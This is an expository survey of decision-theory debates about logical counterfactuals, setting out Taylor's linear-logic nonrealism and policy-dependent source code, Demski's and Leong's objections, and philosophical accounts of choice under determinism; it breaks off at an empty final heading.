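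A looser map doesn't help if the agent can deduce the single action it will take. In the model, the agent can apply its belief that it is M only through the rules MachineFive and MachineTen. Each rule needs a token that the agent gets only by acting, so before it acts, it cannot deduce its own choice from M's output. An agent that could do so could find out what M returns, do the opposite, and thereby prove that M returns both "Five" and "Ten".

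The agent might still work out M's output mathematically before spending Start. Taylor says the model would fail if M had to answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could run M for that many steps and then defy the result. Without a deadline, no fixed amount of simulation is sure to be enough. Reasoning about M also becomes harder the longer M runs, and M runs for as long as the agent is deciding. If M never halts, it returns nothing and the agent never acts or gets a token, so the model covers this case without further rules.

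Any agent one could build faces deadlines. Taylor's earlier argument about computer C allowed for them, but only because computation takes time. In the linear-logic model, deduction takes no time and Start remains available however much the agent deduces, so a deadline gives the agent a head start on its own program that a real agent would not have. Making each step of computation use up a resource might repair this, and linear logic is well suited to expressing such a rule, but Taylor's model does not include one.

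### An agent assured of its own action

The rules keep the agent from connecting M to its action in advance, but it might still learn what M returns, either from someone else or by finding a proof. Taylor's appendix covers the case where an agent that still has Start becomes certain that M returns "Five". It can then reason as follows.

1. If I take the ten, I get the token ITookTen.
2. By MachineTen, M returns "Ten".
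3. M also returns "Five", and it cannot return both. This contradiction gives the statement that linear logic writes as 0.
4. Anything follows from 0, including that I have $1,000,000.

Linear logic thus keeps the principle of explosion, and limiting the use of premises does not remove spurious counterfactuals. Taylor's solution relies on the agent's goal of getting the highest payoff it can guarantee. If the agent is assured that it will take the five, taking the ten appears to guarantee a million dollars, so it takes the ten. M then returns "Ten", which makes the assurance false, so nobody can correctly assure the agent that it will take the five.

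By the same argument, the agent cannot have a correct assurance that M returns "Ten". With that assurance, it could derive that taking the five yields a million dollars, and it would take the five. So the agent takes the ten but can never be sure beforehand that it will, even though an outsider who studies the problem can easily predict this.

All this depends on the agent treating a contradiction as favourable. From 0 the agent can derive a payoff of a million dollars, but it can also derive a payoff of nothing. A cautious agent might notice the second derivation and take the five instead of the ten. M would then return "Five", and the assurance would be correct because the agent believed it. Taylor acknowledges this danger of a self-fulfilling prophecy but replies that it does not arise for an agent that builds its plans to maximise guaranteed utility. Such an agent ranks a plan by the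 best payoff it can prove for that plan, and a proof that the plan also yields nothing does not lower the rank. Linear logic does not require this way of ranking plans, which serves the purpose that playing chicken served in Taylor's earlier proposal.

Checking that a proof is valid does not protect an agent from spurious proofs. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it solves the problem on its own. A malicious proof searcher can make this agent fail by giving it a valid but spurious proof.

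Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, had already shown how much depends on the value an agent gives to contradictions, and Taylor regards her solution as essentially the same as his. For each action, his agent goes down an ordered list of possible payoffs and records the first one it can prove the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. If the agent can prove that it will not take some action, it can prove every payoff for that action, so it records the first payoff on the list, which is in effect the value it gives to a contradiction.

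Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem the list for the ten begins with 0 and the list for the five begins with 5. Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes the five. If both lists begin with 10, it takes the ten. He proves that agents of this class are guaranteed to take the best action, whatever the true payoffs are, if and only if the list for every action begins with the highest possible payoff or with infinity, which amounts to optimism about contradictions.

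The class is narrow. Benson-Tilsen's agent has an oracle that tells it whether any given statement has a proof, so no computer could run it, and it can always prove the payoffs in its universe. He was also uneasy about the result because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he did not know whether it would keep this feature if it could rewrite its code. Taylor had accepted that Troll Bridge is a problem for playing chicken, and it threatens her model for the same reason.

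### What the formalism adds

Demski asked what linear logic let Taylor do that she could not do another way. Her treatment of spurious counterfactuals was already known, and he thought she was using the logic only to describe a world. He had heard more radical suggestions, in which the agent could use the fact of its action only once and so could not complete the self-referential reasoning behind spurious proofs. Taylor's model does not restrict the agent's reasoning in this way.

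She replied that the five-and-ten problem is hard even without spurious proofs, since causal and evidential decision theory both have trouble with it and nobody has fully formalised the timeless and updateless theories. She then compared her model with modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory written in the logic of provability. Her model needs no infinite proof search, handles problems with several steps more elegantly, and also works for an agent that does not know its source code. She also found it better motivated, because each of its rules describes something the agent can do or something it can learn by acting, whereas modal UDT searches for material conditionals without a clear reason why an agent should care about them.

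The reply about source code is the easiest to confirm, because dropping MachineFive and MachineTen leaves the plan for the ten intact. But as Taylor notes, the agent can then no longer take account of dependencies that run through its code, such as the one between it and its twin. A logic of irreversible change is a natural fit for several-step problems, but the five-and-ten model has only one step. On the infinite search, the model describes which plans are valid but not how an agent finds them. A short search is enough in the five-and-ten problem because the plan for the ten is short.

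Chris Leong, a LessWrong author with his own account of counterfactuals, made a broader objection in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*. He thought spurious counterfactuals arise only because some theorists use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals so they can reuse proof-based systems. He argued that almost any other formalism would avoid them, so avoiding them is little evidence that a formalism represents counterfactuals well. He wanted theorists to rely more on philosophical arguments.

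Taylor answered that she had put spurious counterfactuals in an appendix because she expected readers to ask about them. Her main aim was a well-defined framework with choices that the agent believes match the results of a particular machine. She added that the five-and-ten problem affects theories that don't search for proofs. An evidential agent certain of taking the five has no defined expectation for taking the ten. A causal agent has one, but gets it by imagining a physically impossible event, and a demon that destroyed the universe whenever a physical law was broken would upset its calculations. Leong conceded that the problem was broader than he had realised, though he still thought it hard only for systems with a particular weakness.

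Taylor's own appendix is evidence against Leong's expectation that a new formalism will avoid the problem by default, since linear logic needed the old remedy. Leong's point about language is stronger. Taylor had spoken elsewhere of an AI "believing in" free will, and Leong preferred to say that the AI models its situation as though it had free will. Taylor's model does not require the AI to hold such a belief, just as rounding numbers to simplify a calculation does not require believing that they are whole.

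Little work has followed directly from the model. Taylor cited it in a later exchange with Leong as a way of reconciling free will with determinism, but none of Taylor's LessWrong posts from June 2024 to January 2026 mentions it in the title. The closest recent work has a separate origin. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026), in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, start from causal models in which an analyst can set any variable to any value. They object that an analyst using such models can blame someone for not doing what they could not have done. In one of their examples, aborting would have prevented an accident, but the alarm left the operator too little time to abort. They therefore count an alternative as available only if the agent could reach it through a sequence of permitted actions, each of which uses up some of the agent's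 limited resources.

Taylor and Chakraborty et al. both use resource consumption to decide which alternatives an agent has. But their theory still evaluates an action not taken by replacing the equation that determined the agent's actual action, so it assumes the kind of fact that a nonrealist denies. They do not consider an agent that knows the program producing its actions.

### Taylor's changes of mind

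Taylor named counterfactual nonrealism in her 2020 post *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*. When she published it, she had just switched from that view to its rival, policy-dependent source code, which holds that an agent with a different policy would have had different code. The linear-logic model moved her back towards nonrealism, though she said she was still not confident.

The model gave her precise senses in which counterfactuals do and do not exist. She had become less worried about judging other agents and more worried that policy-dependent source code requires many deterministic universes, while nonrealism requires only one.

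She did not explain how the model helps with judging other agents, but it suggests a way. After an agent has taken the five, an observer can note that Start was enough to prove End ⊗ $10 and that the agent built a worse proof. This criticism relies on the rules for the two actions, which hold whatever the agent did. It works only if the observer leaves out what M returned. With Ret(M, "Five") among the premises, the plan of taking the ten again leads to 0, from which the observer can derive any payoff.

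The model helps less with the conflict between earlier and later choices. Its plans start from the agent's current state, so an agent that has already seen heads in counterfactual mugging has no plan in which paying benefits it. The agent therefore still refuses to pay, as it did under subjective implication decision theory.

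## Policy-dependent source code

On the rival view that Taylor preferred in 2020, there are facts about what an agent would have done, but only if it had run a different program. The robot that saw code A and took X asks what would have happened if it had taken Y after seeing A. Taylor thinks this question is mistaken, because a robot that takes Y on seeing A is not running A and so would have seen some other code.

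This view is less sceptical than counterfactual nonrealism. In the comments on *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Taylor said she wanted to be a nonrealist about logical counterfactuals but a realist about some other counterfactuals. A world in which the robot runs a different program and takes Y is consistent, since programmers can write more than one program.

### One program, one policy

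A program computes only one policy, because it returns only one action for each history of observations. Many programs can compute the same policy, but an agent with a different policy must have a different program.

Taylor gives no formula, but one can write her claim as a function S that takes a policy π and returns the program the agent would have if π were its policy. The program has to compute that policy:

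run(S(π), h) = π(h) for every history h.

Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem reads its own program and then takes a bill. Three of its possible policies are as follows.

| Policy | Program it would have, and read | Bill it would take | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the ten | A | ten | $10 |
| Take the five on reading A, otherwise the ten | B | ten | $10 |
| Always take the five | C | five | $5 |

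The policy in the middle row differs from the first policy only if the agent reads A. But an agent with this policy has program B, so it reads B, takes the ten, and never acts on that difference. The difference is still a real feature of the program, because running B on the input "A" would return "five".

No policy leads an agent to read A and take the five. If an agent with policy π reads A, then S(π) is A, so π prescribes whatever A returns on the input "A", which is "ten". The worlds that Taylor's agent compares therefore do not include the one the robot was trying to imagine.

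The three policies are worth $10, $10 and $5, so the agent rejects always taking the five. The tie between the other two depends on the agent reading its program correctly, and one commenter objected that something might interfere with what it sees. If there is a chance ε that an agent with program B reads A by mistake, the policy of taking the five only on reading A is worth 10 − 5ε dollars, so always taking the ten is better.

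The function S cannot cover every policy. There are more functions from programs to bills than there are programs, so some policies have no program that computes them. This does not limit the agent, which is itself a program and could never have followed those policies.

An observer can now criticise an agent that took the five. The agent had program C, but if its policy had been to always take the ten, it would have had program A and received $10. The observer can say this even after working out exactly what C returns, whereas under nonrealism an observer who knew that had nothing to compare.

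Choosing a whole policy also removes the conflict between earlier and later choices. Taylor's agent pays in counterfactual mugging because paying on heads is the better policy on average. It refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, as long as its model of the world does not make the termites depend on its policy. In Newcomb's problem, it takes only the opaque box, because a predictor who reads its program would read a different program if its policy were different.

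### What the agent sees now and what it does later

Most models of an agent in an environment assume that what the agent sees depends only on what it has already done. Taylor calls this assumption linear interactive causality, and her proposal drops it. Suppose the agent reads its program at nine o'clock and takes a bill at ten. If it would take the $5 bill whatever it read, its program is C, so it reads C at nine. What it sees at nine therefore depends on what it would do at ten.

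What the programmers wrote also depends on the agent's policy. Demski suspected that the proposal only moved the contradiction, because a world in which the agent has program B might conflict with the process by which the programmers wrote A. Taylor replied that an agent that sees B should expect to learn that the programmers wrote B and that something in the process was different. She would trace the difference back to different initial conditions, laws of physics, or random events, or to different facts about which agent in the world one is. She admitted that the theory was not worked out, but she had not yet found a contradiction in it.

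A commenter thought the theory could be viable because physics is nearly reversible, so one could describe choosing one box in Newcomb's problem as causing the earlier prediction. The commenter only sketched the idea and did not claim to know enough physics to evaluate it.

Taylor sees the loss of linear interactive causality as the proposal's main drawback, because it makes problems harder to analyse. She suggested looking for simpler classes of environment in which the usual assumption is safe. But she wrote that nobody should use that assumption for an agent that learns its own code, because it brings back the contradictory world.

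### Updating on logic but not on observations

Only the policy that A computes is compatible with reading A. An agent that treated "I have read A" as settled would therefore have no other policies to compare, so it must choose its policy as if it had not yet read A. This is why Taylor says that the proposal leads naturally to updateless decision theory, whereas nonrealism leads to timeless decision theory.

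Demski objected that an agent that set aside its mathematical reasoning as well as its observations would have no reason to trust its beliefs about what each program does. It takes reasoning to find out that C returns "five", for example. Taylor replied that her agent is updateless only about observations, and uses everything it has proved or calculated.

The proposal removes the conflict between earlier and later choices when the predictor in counterfactual mugging flips a coin, but not when the outcome depends on a calculation. Suppose the predictor uses a digit of pi instead, with an odd digit counting as heads. If Taylor's agent has calculated that the digit is odd, it compares policies given that fact, and paying only loses $10. The agent therefore refuses, although before the calculation it would have wanted to be an agent that pays.

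Demski liked the different treatment of logical and empirical uncertainty because nobody had found a way to treat the two alike, except by updating on everything. But it still felt wrong to him for them to be so different.

An agent that uses its proofs is normally open to spurious counterfactuals, and nonrealism needed a rule such as playing chicken with the universe to block them. Taylor thinks her second proposal needs no such rule. A spurious counterfactual depends on a proof that the agent will take a certain action, which shows what the agent's program, A, returns. But an agent that accepts policy-dependent source code believes that it would not have A if it acted differently. The proof therefore has no bearing on the other action, and the agent can still work out what that action would bring.

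In the table, the agent may prove that A returns "ten" and even that A is its own program. It can still calculate that the last policy yields $5 by evaluating S at that policy, which gives C, and working out what C does. This is no more contradictory than running a program on an input it did not receive. The agent has to use S as a function that it evaluates at different policies. If it instead looked for proofs of "if my policy is to always take the five, I get x", it would again be using conditionals with a false first half, which are true for every x.

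The argument therefore assumes that the agent already has S, or something that does the same job. Taylor suggested that the agent's model of the world could predict what it would observe under each policy, with physics and other theories constraining the model without fully determining it. She said that learning such a model is a problem for any approach. The proposal describes what an agent should compare, but it does not yet give a procedure that anyone could program. Taylor also left open whether Troll Bridge is a problem for the proposal, since that depends on how the agent imagines having different code. She called many ways of imagining this "stupid", such as inserting special cases into the program, and a version of Troll Bridge could punish them.

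### The selves with a built-in exception

Demski's main objection concerned the worlds in which the agent would have a different program. He imagined an agent that repeatedly chooses between a left path, which it has learned from long experience always yields 10, and a right path, which would yield 5. To consider going right, the agent has to imagine a version of itself that goes right despite the same experience. The most probable world containing such an agent might be very different from the real one. For example, it might be a world where this repeated choice hardly ever arises and going right is likely to yield 100, in which case the agent would go right.

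Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals have a similar problem, because it is also strange to imagine a known optimising program going right when left is obviously best. If an agent goes right, it is more reasonable to conclude that it is not a pure optimiser. Someone who adopts a policy of going right on the hundredth turn should therefore expect to learn that their code is not a pure optimiser's.

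Demski felt that she had missed the point, and made his example more exact. For each number N, he imagined an "exception-self" whose code has this rule: after at least N turns, go right if you have gone right at most 1/N of the time so far. He supposed that the worlds that produce agents with such odd code are a bit wild, and that 10% of them are far richer than the real world could ever be. Then at least one of the first ten or so exception-selves probably lives in a very rich world.

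Suppose that its N is 10. Once the agent has gone left for ten turns, the exception-self would go right. The agent notices that going right now fits the code of an agent in a rich world, while going left does not, so going right looks better. It goes right until its share of right turns is above a tenth, goes left until the share falls back to a tenth, and then repeats the cycle. In the long run, it goes left no more than about 90% of the time. If right yields 5, it averages about 9.5 a turn instead of 10. Demski described the agent as copying a lucky agent exactly, because doing anything else would prove that it was unlucky.

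The size of the loss depends on how common rich worlds are. If only 1% of the exception-selves lived in one, the first would turn up at around N = 100, and the agent would lose about 0.05 a turn. Demski warned that he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason, and Taylor had given no decision procedure to check the example against. But choosing a whole policy in advance does not protect the agent from this mistake, because it chooses the policy based on the evidence the policy gives about its world, just as an evidential agent chooses an act based on the evidence the act gives.

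Taylor replied by asking what it means not to be a pure optimiser. Under the standard theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a utility function summarises a consistent pattern of choices. If an agent has some idea U of its goals and adopts a policy that does not maximise U, then U is not its real utility function. When it imagines going right on the tenth turn, it has to accept one of these conclusions:

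- going right maximises U after all;
- it is maximising something other than U;
- it is not a maximiser of anything.

Logical counterfactuals hold the optimising program fixed and suppose that it returns "right", so a theorist who uses them has to accept the first conclusion. Taylor considers this the strangest of the three. It is easy to imagine an agent with other goals or with none, but hard to imagine how going right could maximise U. She admits that worlds with such agents may be problematically strange, since an agent that makes many exceptional choices has evidence that it came from an unusual process. This resembles the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and she expects her proposal to have much in common with evidential decision theory. She thinks that analysing the lesion problem again might help but is not sure that she has the right concepts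 yet.

Demski said that all of this made sense to him and that he found the direction more plausible than he had at first, but he still expected it to fail because of the problem he had sketched. They did not pursue this part of the dispute further.

Taylor's reply shows that an optimiser that chooses wrongly is stranger than an agent that isn't an optimiser. Demski's objection, however, depended on the payoffs in the imagined world, not on its strangeness. If we suppose that the optimising program returns "right" and change as little else as possible, the payoff for going right is still 5. Taylor's supposition that the agent isn't an optimiser is logically tidier, but it can change that payoff to 100, and then the agent makes a bad choice.

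### Which other program?

To imagine having a different policy, the agent also has to choose a particular program, and many programs always take the five. One commenter argued that this brings back the problem of judging other agents' choices, because there is no single program B that determines what would have happened. Taylor agreed that her proposal leaves the alternative program undetermined. She said this does not matter in most decision problems, and that in some there is a family of programs the agent could assume, but that it still presents theoretical problems.

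In the five-and-ten problem, any program that always takes the five gets $5, so the agent can pick any of them. The choice matters if something in the world responds to the program's text as well as its behaviour. Suppose a predictor fills a box only for agents whose programs are short enough for her to read. Two programs that act alike on every input may then receive different amounts, and the policy alone does not determine which of them the agent would have had. Chris Leong later called the proposal potentially promising in a comment on *$1000 USD prize: Circular Dependency of Counterfactuals*, but he too asked how one would justify it.

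Another commenter suggested that the agent's program in the imagined world is A′, which is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this situation. The idea comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals, which the commenter and some colleagues had extended to models written as computer programs. Taylor accepted this as one version of her proposal, the one that changes the code as little as possible.

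However, A′ is itself an exception-self, an ordinary program with one odd choice built in. If the agent infers from A′ that the programmers had some motive for writing in an exception, it is again considering Demski's unusual worlds. It can avoid them by changing the program but not its history, but then it imagines a world in which the programmers wrote A and the robot runs A′, with nothing to explain the difference. This is the kind of mismatch that Demski first asked about.

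In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the verdict depends on where the change is made. Suppose program A cooperates. If the agent imagines changing only its own copy, the twin still runs A and cooperates, so defecting appears to yield 11 rather than 10. Both twins reason this way, both defect, and each gets 1. If the agent instead supposes that the programmers wrote A′, which defects, and loaded it onto both machines, defecting yields 1, so the agent cooperates. Tracing the difference back to the programmers, as Taylor does, gives the better result here but causes trouble in Demski's case.

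### Would the past or the laws have been different?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about any agent's choices in a deterministic world. Causal decision theorists tell an agent to hold fixed whatever it cannot influence. *Decision-making under determinism* gives the example of a twin who faced a similar problem yesterday and raised their arm. The agent cannot control what the twin did or the laws of nature, so it should hold both fixed. But in a deterministic world, the past and the laws together determine what the agent does now.

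Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, sets out four plausible claims that cannot all be true if the laws are deterministic:

1. If you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated.
2. If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If you had chosen differently, something that is actually true would have been false.
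4. If certain things would have been true, whatever necessarily follows from them would have been true as well.

Deterministic laws and initial conditions fix everything else that happens. The first, second and fourth claims therefore imply that everything would have been the same if you had chosen differently, which contradicts the third.

David Lewis rejected the first claim. On his account, the past would have been the same until shortly before the choice, when a small violation of the laws, a "miracle", would have led you to choose differently. Cian Dorr rejects the second claim, holding that the laws would have been the same but the past would have been different all the way back. Rejecting the third claim would mean that nothing depends on what anyone chooses. Gallow wants to keep the first three claims, so he has to give up the fourth, which means he can no longer freely combine everything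 that would have been true and draw conclusions from it.

Taylor's list of ultimate differences includes different laws and different initial conditions. If the laws are deterministic, random events can't explain the difference, so unless facts about which agent one is can explain it, she must side with Lewis or Dorr. Tracing the agent's code back through its programmers is much closer to Dorr's approach, and is open to an objection that Williamson and Sandgren (2021) raise in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* against changing the distant past: it sounds wrong to say that if you had dropped a cup, the early stages of the big bang would have been different.

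*Counterfactual Decision Theory* offers some help by arguing that if you had acted differently, either the laws or the past would have been different, even though your act cannot cause either to be different. Taylor can likewise hold that if the robot had chosen differently, it would have contained other programmers' code, without claiming that its choice causes anything in the past.

An example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, discussed in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* (McNamara, 2024), gives a reason to be careful with such claims when making decisions. Fred stands on a high roof with no net below, then steps down without jumping. One person says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another says that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Both seem right, because the first holds the missing net fixed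 and the second holds Fred's character fixed. Philosophers call the second a backtracking counterfactual, since it changes the past to make sense of the supposed act. Fred should not rely on it when deciding whether to jump.

"If I had taken Y, I would have had different code" is also a backtracking counterfactual. Demski's agent goes right because agents who go right tend to live in rich worlds, much as Fred might jump because people like him jump only when there is a net. Lewis thought that only non-backtracking counterfactuals show what an act causes.

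Dorr's account suggests a way to limit how much the past must differ for the agent to choose differently. Kment points out in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that very small differences might be enough. McNamara describes Dorr's closest world as one with the same laws and large-scale history but a different microscopic history. An agent using this standard would consider the world most like its own except that the agent goes right, which is not unusually rich, rather than the world that most probably contains someone who goes right. Demski's problem would then disappear, but somebody would have to define similarity between worlds precisely enough for a program to use.

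### Bets on the past and the laws

Whether one changes the past or the laws matters to an agent that can bet on them. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised cases of this kind as objections to causal decision theory, and Gallow adapts two of them. In both, you are certain that the laws are deterministic. In one, you bet on whether a miracle ever occurs, and you are certain that none does. In the other, you bet on whether the initial conditions of the universe were c, and you are certain that they were. The payoffs are the same:

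| | No miracle, or initial conditions c | A miracle, or other initial conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Bet a is obviously better, since you are certain that the left-hand column is the true one. But suppose you accept Lewis's account and are betting on miracles. If you are going to take a, you expect $10, and you think that if you had taken b there would have been a miracle and you would have won $11. If you are going to take b, you expect $1, and you think that if you had taken a there would have been a miracle and you would have won nothing. Either way, b looks better by $1, so causal decision theory recommends it. Dorr's account gives the right answer about miracles but the same kind of wrong answer about initial conditions.

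Taylor's proposal does not settle how her agent would bet on the past. Suppose that initial conditions c lead to an agent that takes a. The policy of taking b then goes with other initial conditions, d. If the bet would still have been about c, the agent expects $11 from b and takes it. It wins only $1, because the actual initial conditions were c, as it believed, and they turn out to lead to b. But if the agent would have learned that the conditions were d and received a bet about d, it expects only $1 from b, so it takes a. Taylor treats the robot's sight of its own code in this second way, since the robot would not have seen that code with another policy. Her proposal gives good advice here only if the agent works out what it would have learned, and what bet people would have offered it, in the other world.

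Philosophers who want to keep causal decision theory have tried to rule out the bad comparisons directly. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) imagine Simone, who can bet on a claim H about the past that she is 99% sure is true. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. But she also knows that H and the laws of nature together determine that she will not bet, so if she bets, H must be false and she loses. Weighing the two outcomes at 99% and 1% still makes the bet look worth about $9,900.

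Their remedy is to exclude any combination of an act and a state of the world that would violate the laws, then rescale the probabilities of the remaining states. For the act of betting, the only state left is the one where H is false, so the bet is worth −$10 and Simone refuses. An agent that believes in determinism but doesn't know which of its acts the past rules out excludes nothing and reasons as usual.

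Taylor's robot would fare differently under Sandgren and Williamson's rule. Once it is certain that its code is A and that A returns X, it has to rule out Y in every state it thinks possible. The rule permits an act only if at least one state remains for it, so the robot may not take Y, and the rule provides no estimate of what Y would have brought. Likewise, an agent that had somehow become certain that the past and the laws of nature determined it to take the five would have to take it. Taylor's agent could still compare the ten with the five, because it would attribute taking the ten to a different program.

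The remedy may also undermine the causal theorist's preferred answer in Newcomb's problem, which is to take both boxes. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the remedy can guarantee this answer. Trouble might arise if the laws and the past make the predictor infallible. Taking both boxes when the opaque one is full would then require a violation of the laws, and so would taking only the opaque box when it is empty. With those combinations excluded, taking both boxes yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000.

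Kment accepts that determinism affects how one should choose. On his theory, an agent should evaluate each act by assuming that the act is compatible with everything the decision does not causally affect. An agent certain that such facts determine its action should therefore use evidential decision theory, while an agent certain that they do not should use causal decision theory. An agent that is unsure should take a weighted average of the two evaluations.

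Taylor's robot knows that its action follows from code that somebody wrote long before. On Kment's theory it should therefore reason evidentially, and it would take one box for much the same reason as on Taylor's theory. But it would evaluate single acts after making its observations, so it would pay in XOR blackmail, where an agent choosing a whole policy refuses. Kment's theory also does not need S, or any decision about which program the robot would otherwise have had. The theory does not help an agent that is already certain of its act, because the evidential value of the alternatives is then undefined.

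Williamson and Sandgren propose a remedy that Taylor would reject. They consider a scientist who is nearly certain that some deterministic laws hold and must endorse or deny them in a paper. On Lewis's account, if the laws hold and she endorses them, they would have been false if she had denied them, so her denial would have been correct. Causal decision theory therefore lets her deny what she is almost sure is true. To avoid this, Williamson and Sandgren allow impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are as they actually are but she does something they rule out.

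To keep these worlds from collapsing into ones where everything is true, Williamson and Sandgren borrow the philosopher Daniel Nolan's idea that, other things being equal, a world is closer to ours the fewer impossible things it contains. A world where Hobbes secretly squared the circle but nothing else changed is fairly close, while a world where every statement is true is extremely far away. They do not defend a precise ranking of the worlds. Taylor argues that one can reason only so far about an incoherent world before reaching a contradiction, and a programmer using this remedy would have to specify how far.

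## Counterfactuals as constructions chosen for their usefulness

Lewis, Dorr and Taylor give different accounts of what else would have been different if an agent had acted otherwise. Chris Leong thinks it is a mistake to ask which account is true.

Leong compares counterfactuals to the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about a ship whose crew replaces every part over the years. If someone then builds a second ship from the discarded parts, it is unclear which of the two is the Ship of Theseus. He argues that people invented the name and can define it in whatever way is most useful. A museum might care about the old planks and a tax collector about who owns the ship, and neither would have the facts wrong.

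He treats counterfactuals the same way. Like the nonrealist, he thinks the universe contains no alternatives to what an agent actually does, so people have to construct them. This goes for logic too. One can build a model in which 1 + 1 is 3, but standard logic contains no fact about what else would then be true. He nevertheless expects several constructions to be useful, each for a different kind of question.

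### Raw counterfactuals

Chris Leong's earlier view was less permissive. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), he argued that one kind of counterfactual, the raw counterfactual, underlies all the others. A raw counterfactual is a fully consistent state of the world that fits what the agent knows. You produce one by building a causal model of the world and altering parts of it so that the whole remains consistent. If there are several, the agent picks the one with the highest utility.

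Causal decision theory uses inconsistent worlds instead. If you defect in a prisoner's dilemma and ask what would have happened if you had cooperated, the causal theorist imagines that you are the kind of person who defects until the moment of decision, when you magically cooperate. Leong thinks this is a good shortcut because it usually gives the same answer as a consistent world in which you were always going to cooperate, and nobody has enough data to work out that world in full. The shortcut fails in Newcomb's problem, where the kind of person you were affects what is in the box. He concludes that anyone who cares about what could have been must ultimately refer to raw counterfactuals, since an inconsistent world could not have existed.

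Functional decision theory supposes that f(x) = b when f(x) is really a. Leong would instead find a different function f′ that resembles f and has f′(x) = b, then substitute it for f everywhere that depends on the agent's decision. This is close to Taylor's policy-dependent source code and has the same gap, because Leong does not say how f′ must resemble f.

Sometimes only one world fits what the agent knows. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, only an agent that will leave the $1,000 behind sees a full box, so an agent that sees the $1,000,000 has only one possible action. Leong proposes erasing information, in this case both what the agent will do and the fact that it sees the money. That leaves two worlds, one in which the agent sees a full box and leaves with $1,000,000, and one in which it sees an empty box and leaves with $1,000.

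Erasure also handles the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the five with some probability p. It can calculate that its average payoff is 10 − 5p dollars, which is highest when p is zero. Because it has forgotten its own program, it cannot prove that taking the ten yields nothing. Leong describes playing chicken with the universe as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten these facts about itself.

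An agent that erases everything about how it decides may be unable to give an option a definite value. Suppose that an agent that takes one box in the transparent problem can then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent that takes both can choose between nothing and $10,000,000. Taking one box has no definite value after the erasure, because some agents that take one box then choose $1,000 and others choose $2,000. Leong proposes comparing policies that cover all the choices. The best policy that starts with one box is worth $1,002,000 and the best that starts with two is worth $10,001,000, so the agent should take both.

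### A mouse, a cat and a contradiction

Leong later gave up the claim that every useful counterfactual gets its meaning from a raw one, though he still considered raw counterfactuals especially natural. Raw counterfactuals presuppose a fixed list of possible worlds, whereas a realistic agent revises its list based on what it observes. An agent may also want to allow for mistakes in its own logic, and it often cannot tell whether a world is consistent until it has finished deciding. For example, a utility maximiser that knows what it is cannot consistently take the worse option, but it has to evaluate the option to find out that it is worse. An agent would therefore find it convenient to assign a value to every candidate world, consistent or not, and choose the best.

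His example is a list with three entries: the mouse is alive, the cat is alive, and the cat is dead. The last two contradict each other, so if the entries are premises in classical logic, the principle of explosion lets one prove that the mouse is dead as well. A program that stores the entries as data can still look up the mouse and find that it is alive, so a utility function that depends only on the mouse has a definite value.

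This prevents explosion, but the program can look up only what someone has put in the list. For example, an agent might actually take only the opaque box, which is full, and we might want to know what would happen if it took both. One programmer might write "takes both, box full" and another "takes both, box empty". The program can read a payoff from either list, but each programmer has had to decide whether changing the act also changes the contents of the box, which a theory of counterfactuals was supposed to settle. Leong raised a related difficulty when he asked why anyone should care which inconsistent list scores best, and he admitted that he had no good answer.

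### Who decides what carries over

In *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*, Leong suggested that readers of a decision problem fill in such gaps by convention. For example, describing Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem, as "a perfect predictor" suggests that Omega would be right whatever you chose. But if you merely learn from an infallible source that Omega will predict your choice correctly, the claim might hold only for the choice you actually make.

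Statements about the boxes vary in the same way. "The first box always contains $1,000" seems to cover every alternative, but without "always" it might describe only the actual one. "The box in front of you contains $1 million" is also ambiguous. The problem could instead say that the box contains either nothing or $1 million, and that in this case it contains $1 million. The first part would then cover the alternatives, and the second only what happened. Leong saw that this undermined erasure. If the wording already shows which facts hold in every alternative, there may be nothing to erase, and if it doesn't, the difficulty is that the problem is ambiguous.

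One reader replied that the paired wordings mean the same thing, arguing that there is only one world and that an agent can only learn which of its beliefs about that world are accurate. Leong largely shared this intuition but thought people could still build a meaningful, though not unique, notion of counterfactuals.

Another commenter accepted that convention governs what people mean by "if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy", just as it governs what they mean by "chair". People agree on what a chair is well enough to fetch one when asked, but someone can use the word correctly without ever sitting on a chair. Similarly, the commenter argued, you can understand what others mean by a counterfactual without having to use it to make decisions. Leong mostly agreed, but still thought that people's different notions of counterfactuals grew out of the same intuitions.

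Philosophers have applied a similar idea to logic. According to *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, a conditional that starts from a logical impossibility can be informative only because words such as "not" and "or" change their meaning to suit another logic, so that the "if" part expresses a coherent claim. This explains how people can discuss such conditionals sensibly, but it is little help to a robot trying to calculate what its own program would have earned under the ordinary meanings. Conventions also cannot change arithmetic, since 68 and 57 would add up to 125 however people used the plus sign, and Leong does not claim otherwise. In his view, convention affects which imagined situations people compare, and by August 2022 he thought this could describe what people do but not establish what they should do.

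### Newcomb's problem under two conventions

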